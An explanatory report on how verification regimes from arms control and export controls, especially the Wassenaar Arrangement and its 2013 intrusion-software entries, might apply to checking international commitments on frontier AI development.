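# What export controls, the Arms Trade Treaty, the WTO and the Paris Agreement offer for verifying AI commitments

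## What verifying an AI commitment involves

Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. The term comes from arms control, where states have argued for decades about inspectors, satellites and declarations. It is now also used for artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and AI companies make promises about their most capable systems, but outsiders can check few of these promises. AI verification could borrow from existing international systems. States in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its parties to weigh risks before they export weapons. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) bring complaints against each other to dispute settlement, and parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change report their emissions and submit the reports to expert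 review. Whether any of this would work for AI depends largely on what there is to check and what information the checking would reveal.

### Evidence, judgement and response

A United Nations panel of government experts (2007) described verification as collecting and analysing information "in order to make a judgement as to whether a party is complying". *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results, and judging whether the parties are complying.

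Both definitions combine evidence and judgement. It is clearer to separate these from each other and from the response to a breach, because different people usually do the three jobs and any one of them can fail on its own. UNIDIR concedes that a finding of non-compliance often rests on a political judgement, in which monitoring results are one factor among several. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar distinction, covering verification and self-reporting but not enforcement.

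*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts the case of Iran's nuclear programme, which shows why the separation matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 because of what it failed to cover and because of American doubts about whether inspections could catch everything, even though the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied.

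In 1988 the UN General Assembly endorsed sixteen principles of verification, which UNIDIR reprints. Under these principles, verification should provide "clear and convincing evidence" in time to be useful. The aim was to deter violations by catching them early enough for the other parties to act, and nobody involved expected verification to be perfect. One principle is awkward to apply to AI because it requires a verification regime to cover all relevant weapons, facilities, locations and activities, which presupposes that somebody can list them.

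Five questions bring out how any such system works:

1. What does the party promise?
2. Who declares the relevant facts?
3. Who checks, and with what access?
4. Who judges whether there has been a breach?
5. What follows a breach?

A system can have a good answer to one of these and no answer at all to the next.

### How an AI model comes about

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a network that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). To set the weights, a developer collects data, mostly text, images and computer code, and writes an algorithm that defines the shape of the network and the rule for adjusting its weights. During the training run, thousands of specialised chips feed the data through the network piece by piece, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.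 Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone who has a copy can run it. Deployment, the stage at which people start using the model, takes two main forms. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and the result is called an open-weight model. Others keep the weights and sell remote access, so users send requests to the developer's computers and get back only the answers. A developer can also use a model internally for months before any outsider sees it.

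Rules on AI often refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. If 50,000 chips each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, they finish in about seventy days. That is a large industrial undertaking, with a building and a power supply. The product, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

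Most of the difficulty in checking AI commitments comes from that contrast. Suppose a developer promises to report every training run above $10^{26}$ operations. A run of that size is a substantial physical event, so an inspector could compare the declared figure with the chips, time and electricity used. It is harder to detect a run that nobody declares, or a large run that a developer splits between sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into showing that declared uses of large-scale computing are what the developer claims and showing that no undeclared ones exist.

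A promise to keep a model's weights from certain users is much harder to check. Copying leaves the original where it was, so an inspector who finds the weights safely in place has learned little about whether a copy has left. There is also a question of meaning to settle before anyone checks anything. If a barred user gets remote access to the model, has the developer broken the promise? (Whether export law treats weights as something one can export is a further problem.)

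A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release looks easier to verify, because an outside evaluator can repeat the test. But the evaluator needs to know that the tested model is the one customers will get, and the commitment must define "release" in a way that addresses internal use. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the work is the same whatever the rule, because the verifier must establish which model, data and code the developer used and then run the tests on those.

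Verification can show that a developer stayed under a compute threshold, or that a model scored below a set mark on a risk test, but not whether the threshold or test captures the danger. Even a perfectly verified commitment to run a test gives little assurance if the test is weak. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

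### What there is to check at the end of 2026

Most international commitments on AI are still being drafted. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands. Only the guardrail on independent experts deals directly with verification, and none is yet precise enough for an inspector to find a breach. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the next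 G20 meeting, in Miami. In October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it did not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

Three weeks before Burnham's announcement, nine governments and nine companies signed a more definite statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is unrelated to the Paris Agreement on climate. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories list verification as one of the areas that urgently need results.

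Applying the five questions shows how far the signatories got. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to keep the means of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. They make the declarations themselves. They will support checks by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing arrangements, which gives evaluators no new right of access. For judging compliance, the signatories refer to standards and oversight by each country's own authorities, and they create no common judge. The text attaches no consequence to a breach. It does offer whistleblowers inside the companies secure and confidential channels, which may turn out to matter more than they seem to.

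An international body to verify AI commitments has so far only been proposed. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, twenty-two leaders and ministers asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Two days later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that states build systems to assess the most advanced models and verify commitments about them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

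The United States and China, the countries with the most to verify, signed neither the September call nor the November declaration. Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers are also absent from the declaration. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the British plan needs the support of both countries.

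### What an inspector learns besides compliance

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted an agreement, they might fail to reach one, and not only because of distrust. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely make arms control deals, even though these would save both sides money, because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections.

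They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm and one that watches. In each period the first state can try to arm in secret, at cost $k$, and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability $\tau$. An arms-control deal deters cheating when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k .$$

$S$ is the value that the deal saves, which can be used to reward compliance, $G$ is what the cheater gains from new weapons compared with being caught, and $\delta$ discounts the future a little. The left side is the reward the cheater would forfeit, multiplied by the chance of exposure (which includes successful attempts, since the new weapons become known). The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Monitoring appears only on the left, so a deal cannot hold if $\tau$ is below some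 minimum.

Inspections raise transparency ($\tau$), but they may also show the inspecting state where the other is weak. If they reveal enough, the inspecting state gains more by attacking or out-arming its rival than by keeping the deal. Transparency must therefore be high enough to verify compliance but low enough to avoid giving the inspecting state this incentive. If no level meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one. In the model, only the leakage of secrets can prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

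Historical cases suggest that fear of exposing secrets can lead states to resist inspection. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The disputed sites were mostly Saddam Hussein's palaces and the premises of the security office that guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspection of its aircraft and army because it would have revealed how empty its stores were. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it could not accept the same at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile plant that could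 detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without recording the design of the others.

Coe and Vaynman say that the trade-off gets worse when the thing to be limited is small, quick to make, possible to make at many sites, or hard to tell from its civilian counterpart, and they contrast warships with cyber weapons. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is a problem in its own right. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to curb a military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. In AI, a very large training run resembles a warship in some ways, while a set of weights is closer to a cyber weapon. Weights are worse in one respect, because the object of the inspection is itself the secret. An inspector can count missiles without being able to build one, but an inspector who takes a copy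 of the weights has the model. The data centre where the weights are kept may also hold customers' data and the code on which a company's lead over its competitors depends.

In the model, detection can approach certainty with enough cooperation, which is reasonable for missile factories but doubtful for a two-terabyte file. The model also describes rival states, while most advanced AI belongs to companies, whose secrets are primarily commercial. This second limitation probably matters less than one might think. The United Nations panel already treated commercial secrets, like national security, as an interest that verification has to respect, and Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

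Coe and Vaynman identify three things that ease the trade-off: a third party that inspects and reports only on compliance, better means of observing from outside, and a more open society on the monitored side. Much of the research on AI concerns a technical version of the third party, equipment that checks a claim without passing on the underlying data. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Political change may also make possible some agreements that the 2019 model rules out. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

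### Beyond the nuclear comparison

Most of these examples come from arms control, and people looking for a precedent for AI tend to choose nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison is attractive because both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could do harm on the scale of whole societies, and the rivalry between the United States and China recalls the Cold War. Advanced chips also seem comparable to uranium and plutonium, as a physical input that governments can count and withhold. OpenAI's leaders proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI in 2023, and by September 2026 a candidate for UN Secretary-General had made the comparison too, as Digital Journal reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

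Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful, while accepting the differences that critics point out. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably. The comparison is still useful because nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, and shows what will not work. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, failed partly because Soviet leaders saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. Countries that are behind in AI could object to a proposal that froze today's ranking for the same reason.

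This defence is partly fair, but Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and a sample chosen that way will tend to contain people who found studying such a case worthwhile. The critics' objections are also strongest against copying the nuclear system's institutions, rather than learning from them, and inspection is the part that people most want to copy.

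Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements for dual-use technologies, looking at each one's purpose and powers, how its members governed it, and how it handled suspected non-compliance.

| Arrangement | Means of checking | Who decides | Episode of suspected non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections of nuclear facilities | Board of 35 states, which can refer cases to the UN Security Council | Iran's secret programme, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002 |
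| START treaties (US and Russian nuclear arsenals) | On-site inspections, satellites, exchange of data | Joint commission, by consensus | Russia halted inspections and in 2023 suspended its participation |
| Chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones that a member cannot refuse | Executive Council of 41 states | Syria used chemical weapons and lost some of its rights as a member |
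| Wassenaar Arrangement | No inspections; members share information and coordinate policy | All members, by consensus | Other states accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections; voluntary sharing of information | Member states, through consultation and review conferences | A secret Soviet programme, which defectors exposed |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and they contrast the inspection powers of the nuclear and chemical bodies with the weakness of the biological convention. The right-hand column also suggests that inspectors are better at confirming or refuting a suspicion than at forming one. Iran was subject to inspection and the Soviet biologists were not, but in both cases informants revealed the secret. Iraq's hidden biological programme came to light in much the same way, after Saddam's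 son-in-law defected. This pattern is a reason to take the whistleblower channels of the Paris Declaration seriously.

Only one of the five, Wassenaar, is an export-control arrangement, and the study includes no trade or climate system. These kinds of system are worth adding because they deal with conditions that nuclear treaties mostly don't face. Export controls apply to products that private firms make and sell to millions of legitimate customers, and they already cover software. The Arms Trade Treaty makes governments consider the particular buyer before a transfer, which is close to what a promise about model weights would require. The WTO has procedures for deciding who is in breach and for authorising retaliation, which the AI texts of 2026 barely address. The Paris Agreement obtains reports from governments that would never have accepted a common target, let alone an inspector with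 a right to enter. All four systems rely heavily on what states declare about themselves. This is a weakness if the concern is deliberate cheating, but they also require far less access than a nuclear inspectorate does, and rivals in AI will be more reluctant to grant access than anything else.

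## The Wassenaar Arrangement and its shared control lists

Of the four systems, the Wassenaar Arrangement is closest to AI in subject matter, because its members already control exports of advanced chips, powerful computers and some software. Its 42 member states keep common lists of arms and dual-use items, and each promises to control exports of everything on them. In practice, a company needs a government licence before it ships a listed item abroad. No outside body checks whether members license exports as they promised.

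### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item to a communist country needed an exception, which any other member could block. But CoCom depended on what companies told their own governments. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for submarine propellers after describing them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. CoCom learned of the sale from a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal.

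The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, when it no longer had an agreed adversary. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding states in 1996, according to a *General Debate Statement* by the head of its secretariat, Molnár (2026). Russia was one of them. Under its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), the Arrangement is not directed against any state. The decision to allow or refuse a transfer is the "sole responsibility" of the exporting state, so no member can veto another's exports. The Arrangement is not a treaty, and members carry out what they agree under their own laws and at their own discretion.

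The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan, South Korea and every EU country except Cyprus. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member, and neither is China. China applied in the 2000s, but SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the application stalled because members still had concerns about its proliferation record, and that China then lost interest.

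Many states outside the group also use its lists, which Molnár calls "a global standard" and a public good. The secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Use by non-members may be the Arrangement's largest effect, although a non-member makes no commitment to anyone by copying a list.

### From a proposal to a licence

The lists change once a year. A member proposes a new entry or an amendment, and government specialists in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands chairs, work out exactly what it should cover. The proposal then goes to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually held in Vienna around the start of December. Members make every decision by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal.

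An adopted entry has no legal force in a member country until that country writes it into national law. The EU's 2025 update covered changes that members had agreed at a plenary ending on 5 December 2024. The European Commission sent its draft to the European Parliament and the member governments in June 2025 and adopted it on 8 September. Parliament and governments then had two months to object, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. The new list took effect on 15 November, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, more than eleven months after the plenary. Other members set their own dates, and Britain plans to bring its latest changes into force on 1 December 2026, according to *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a British government notice reposted by Mr. Sanctions. This pace suits machine tools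 better than AI models, which developers replace within months.

Once an entry is law, a company compares its product with the list, usually without help from officials, and applies for a licence if the product matches. Officials then decide by national criteria, so two members can reach opposite decisions on the same application under the same entry without either breaking its commitments.

### How an entry draws its line

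Most entries identify an item by properties that an engineer can measure. One example is the entry for digital computers, numbered 4A003 in the EU's version of the list. The 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. Software is listed under D and technology under E, so the know-how for building a listed computer has a separate entry.

A computer falls under 4A003 if its "adjusted peak performance" exceeds a limit, which has been 70 weighted teraflops in recent editions. A technical note gives the formula:

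$$\mathrm{APP} = \sum_i W_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is how many trillion calculations processor $i$ can do each second, counting only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long. $W_i$ is a weighting factor of 0.9 for vector processors, a narrowly defined type found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others.

Suppose a server contains eight ordinary processors, each doing 30 trillion such calculations a second. Its score is $8 \times 0.3 \times 30 = 72$, so the exporter needs a licence. With seven processors, the score is 63 and this part of the entry does not apply. Under the notes to the entry, a computer built into a larger machine can take that machine's legal status if the computer is essential to the machine's operation but is not its principal element.

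An exporter in Osaka and an official in Madrid can both do this calculation from a data sheet and get the same answer. This is valuable for verification because it makes a breach of a numerical commitment clear. The AI guardrails that governments proposed in 2026 lack this clarity.

But the number goes out of date. Members first set the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, in 2006, and have since raised it more than ninetyfold as ordinary computers became faster. Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers matters for simulating weather or nuclear explosions, while developers train AI models mostly with shorter numbers, which the formula ignores. A chip designed for AI can therefore score low, and the newer American chip controls use a different measure. (Whether a list entry can capture an AI model itself is a harder matter.)

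### What members tell each other

Members must also give each other information about their licensing. The *Initial Elements*, as amended up to 2002, divide the dual-use list into tiers. Tier 1 is the whole list, and tier 2 is an annex of sensitive items, some of which are classed as very sensitive. The notification duties depend on the tier and cover only exports to non-members.

| What happened | Items | What the member reports | When |
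|---|---|---|---|
| It refused a licence | Tier 1 | Aggregate figures | Twice a year |
| It refused a licence | Tier 2, including very sensitive items | Each refusal | Preferably within 30 days, at the latest within 60 |
| It granted a licence, or a transfer took place | Tier 2 | Aggregate figures | Twice a year |
| It approved a deal that another member had refused in the past three years | Essentially identical transactions | Each approval | Preferably within 30 days, at the latest within 60 |
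| It delivered arms | Major weapons such as tanks, warships and missiles | Quantity, recipient state and, except for missiles, model and type | Every six months |

The fourth row covers undercutting, which is when one member approves a sale that another has refused. Suppose Sweden refuses to license a sensitive laser for a buyer in a non-member country and reports the refusal. A year later, Italy receives an application to sell the same laser to the same buyer. Italy may approve it, because one member's refusal does not bind the others, but it must then tell all the other members within 60 days. The laser may arrive before the notice does. Still, Sweden, whose own company lost the order, will learn that Italy approved the sale, and a government that expects this may hesitate to approve it.

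The rule probably works less well for ordinary items. Members report refusals for these items only as half-yearly aggregates, so Italy might not realise that Sweden had already turned down the same deal. The suggested content for tier 2 licence reports includes the item, the quantity and the destination country, but not the buyer. Members also treat everything they exchange as confidential diplomatic communication, so outsiders cannot tell how often members undercut each other or whether the rule deters any of them.

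Another gap is that the duties apply only to exports to non-members. Russia is a member, so the text as worded does not require members to notify anyone of a sale to Russia.

### Nobody inspects the licensing

The Arrangement does best on the first of the five questions. Members promise to control the items on the lists and to report certain decisions, and the lists' technical parameters make the promise to control items unusually precise. Exporters make declarations to their own governments, and governments make them to each other.

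National officials check exporters through licensing offices and customs. The Arrangement has no inspectors to check those officials, does not audit licences, and gives no member the right to see another's files. A member that wants to know more about a particular transfer can ask through diplomatic channels, but the *Initial Elements* set no deadline for an answer. Licensing and enforcement officers from the member states meet once a year to compare practice. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), adds that every four years members review how well the group functions. Those reviews cover the Arrangement as a whole rather than any one member's licensing.

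The Arrangement also has no body that rules on whether a member has breached its commitments. Members could discuss a suspected breach at the plenary, but any decision would need the suspected member's consent. The *Initial Elements* set out no consequences for a breach and no procedure for suspending or expelling a member, which leaves the other members to respond with their own export policies and sanctions.

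These measures look very weak compared with nuclear inspections, but that probably explains why so many states have joined. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control fails when inspection would reveal too much to a rival. Wassenaar members share some export refusals and some totals, but nothing about their factories, and the United States and Russia could both join on those terms. An AI arrangement on the same terms might attract a similarly wide membership, but it would give its members similarly little assurance.

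### The veto since 2022

Reaching consensus was slow even when members broadly agreed on their concerns. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many members have wanted above all to keep technology from Russia, which can veto any new entry. Wassenaar members have failed to adopt several major proposals since then. SIPRI calls Russia's vetoes of new list items arguably the most significant challenge facing the four export control regimes (the other three cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology). The European Commission, in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), also blamed Russia for how little the regimes changed in 2024.

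The members still agree on some changes to the lists. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, ceramic composites, and parachutes and paragliders. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. These changes are useful because outdated entries waste exporters' and licensing offices' time. Quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, over which governments are competing hardest, do not appear in the chair's account of the year.

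The United States, which did much to build the system, has drawn back from it. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed" contact between its staff and foreign governments. According to SIPRI, the Biden administration often went beyond the shared lists in restricting chip exports to China but actively supported the regimes' work, whereas the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks. China has used controls on critical minerals in a similar way, and has used export controls against Japan after a dispute over Taiwan.

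SIPRI worries that this weakens the reason for having a common list. Regime controls apply to all destinations and rest on a shared security purpose, so a state can accept them without taking sides. If governments tighten and relax controls in trade negotiations, other states have less reason to believe the technical justification for the next entry.

The members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, for the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. By 5 December there was no sign of a public statement on the outcome.

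### Controls without consensus

When Russia has blocked a new entry on the control lists, some governments have adopted it anyway, each under its own law. Export controls that a group of states adopts in parallel, without the agreement of the whole regime, are called plurilateral controls. In the clearest case, Britain, Canada, France and the United States each introduced controls during 2024 on quantum computers with at least 34 qubits (their basic units) and sufficiently low error rates. SIPRI says that members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) inside the Arrangement before states and the EU adopted them.

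In the EU, individual member countries introduced the first parallel controls. A member country can put an item on its own list and notify the Commission, which publishes a compilation of these lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that other EU countries may then require licences for exports of the same item. Because this is optional, an item could need a licence in only some EU countries. In January 2024, the Commission was already arguing for uniform controls across all 27 member countries.

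The legal difficulty was that the Commission can amend the EU list only in line with commitments that member countries have accepted "as members of" the regimes or by ratifying a treaty. In practice, that had meant decisions the regimes had adopted. On 23 May 2025 the 27 governments told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission took this as sufficient, while acknowledging that the Arrangement had not yet added the items to its own list. EU governments thus relied on their Wassenaar membership to control items that a veto had kept off the Wassenaar list. It seems open to argument whether a commitment that the group never adopted counts as one its members accepted "as members". Cyprus also accepted the commitments, although it is not a member of the Arrangement.

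The resulting update of September 2025 introduced controls on quantum technologies, semiconductors and advanced computing, among other things, according to Agence Europe's *EU updates its list of dual-use items subject to export controls* (2025). The Commission used the same method for the update it announced on 14 September 2026, which combined decisions that three of the regimes had taken in 2025 with further commitments by EU countries within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). This update covers some advanced computing chips and assemblies, as well as equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a software company's guide for exporters, also lists tools for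 depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and certain information-security libraries. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026.

Two annual updates in a row suggest that the method has become routine, at least in the EU. But governments can copy a list entry more easily than they can copy the exchange of information that is supposed to stop one member from undercutting another. The *Initial Elements* require members to report refusals only for items on the shared lists. If Canada refuses to license a quantum computer under its own parallel control, it may tell Japan but doesn't have to.

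The United States has also gone further on its own. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced new controls on advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), including some for data centres that sell computing power remotely to companies based in countries of concern. It extended licence requirements to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because it saw a higher risk of diversion there, meaning that goods would be passed to unauthorised users. None of the five belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The bureau also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or by downgrading their status under US export rules. The Arrangement has no comparable way to monitor countries, judge their conduct or penalise them. The United States can do all three itself because other countries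 need American chip technology.

Allies do not always welcome US pressure to match its export controls. On 30 November the EU told Washington not to impose on Europe its restrictions on chip exports to China, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties had already introduced a bill, the MATCH Act, to bring partner countries' exports of chipmaking equipment into line with American controls. SIPRI cites American observers who think such an effort would probably fail unless the United States returned to negotiating with its partners.

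### Whether the Arrangement still works

The regime is arguably paralysed. A hostile member can block any entry, the member that used to lead has pulled back, and the most important new controls of the past few years have taken effect outside the shared lists. Some commentators have concluded that willing states should set up a replacement.

SIPRI disagrees, arguing that the regimes still play a unique role because they have kept functioning while the proposed alternatives have gained little support. Its yearbook chapter on 2025, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, adds that states increasingly act alone or through other frameworks, but that nobody has made a significant effort to dismantle the existing regimes.

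The lack of a rival group is weak evidence for SIPRI's view, because a new group would need American leadership, or at least participation, and Washington was cutting back on this kind of cooperation. The content of the parallel controls is better evidence. Four governments are unlikely to have arrived separately at a threshold of 34 qubits. They may have agreed on some of the wording privately, outside Wassenaar meetings, but their specialists had already discussed the subject together for years, which left much less to agree on. The EU's updates also depend on commitments that its governments made within the Arrangement. So the technical work in Vienna still shapes what many states control, even when the plenary cannot adopt the result.

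This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because specialists from rival states can apparently keep discussing technical limits even when their governments barely talk, and willing governments can then adopt those limits on their own. But the governments that adopt them will tend to be the ones that others worried about least. SIPRI suggests that members reconsider China's application, which might encourage China to bring its controls closer to the agreed lists. Because members decide by consensus, admission would also give China a veto over every future entry on chips and computers.

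## The attempt to control intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

The fullest test so far of a shared control list on software began in December 2013, when the Wassenaar members added hacking tools of the sort that companies sell to police forces and intelligence agencies. The Wassenaar entry for digital computers works because anyone can calculate whether a machine exceeds the limit, but no such calculation is possible for hacking tools. Kevin Wolf, then the head of US dual-use export controls, told a congressional hearing that no export control regime had listed offensive cyber tools before (House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2016). Security companies soon objected that the entry also covered tools they used to defend their customers, and the United States did not bring a version of it into force until March 2022.

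### The sales behind the new entries

The Arab Spring drew attention to Western companies whose surveillance software helped governments spy on dissidents, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). Human rights groups sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that, activists said, had enabled torture. The Ethiopian government used technology from Gamma International, a company based in Britain and Germany, against someone in Maryland. Maurer (2016) told Congress in a briefing that Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, had discovered this, rather than the US government.

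Existing export controls did not cover some of these products. Critics blamed Britain and France for allowing the sales, and each government proposed a new control-list entry. The British proposal covered tools for breaking into individual phones and computers, while the French one covered systems that search the internet traffic of a whole city or country. Most of the later argument was about the British proposal.

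### What the members defined and what they controlled

The members defined intrusion software as software "specially designed" or altered to evade antivirus programs and other monitoring tools, or to get past a device's protective measures. It must also extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Notes to the definition exclude several kinds of product, including debuggers (which programmers use to find faults), software that enforces copyright, and software for tracking lost devices.

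The members controlled equipment and programs specially built to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. They also controlled the know-how, which export law calls "technology", for developing it. Suppose a company sells a police force a spying package. The control covers the system that the police use to send and direct the spying program, but not the program that ends up on a suspect's phone. It also covers the company's unpublished notes on how to develop such programs.

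Wolf told Congress that anyone with a phone might unknowingly be carrying malware, and that the members did not want to make such people liable. They also meant to leave security researchers alone. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a legal analysis site, that the targets were large commercial systems such as Gamma's FinFisher. Just Security doubted that the wording would achieve this, because it is unclear when code is "specially designed" to install intrusion software rather than other software.

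The French entry also described products by what they do, but it covered only products that met every condition on a long list. A product had to work on a network of national or large regional scale, extract and index the content of messages, search by personal identifiers, and map people's relationships. The campaign group Privacy International had pressed for controls for two years and cautiously welcomed both entries. But in *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, published about a week after the plenary, it warned that the French entry was very narrow and the British one too broad.

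### The American proposal of May 2015

Most members adopted the entries quickly. The EU applied them from the start of 2015, and 31 of the 41 members had adopted them by January 2016. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally issues Wassenaar changes as final rules. This time its officials had begun to worry that the control on know-how reached further than they had understood, so they published a proposed rule and asked for comments.

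Under the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS removed nearly all the usual exceptions, apart from exports to or for the US government. It promised to look favourably on most sales to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, to established commercial partners in friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would presume to refuse a licence for products with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". (A rootkit typically hides its presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

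The proposal also mattered inside the United States, where many security research teams include foreign nationals. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, known as a deemed export, even if both people work in the same office.

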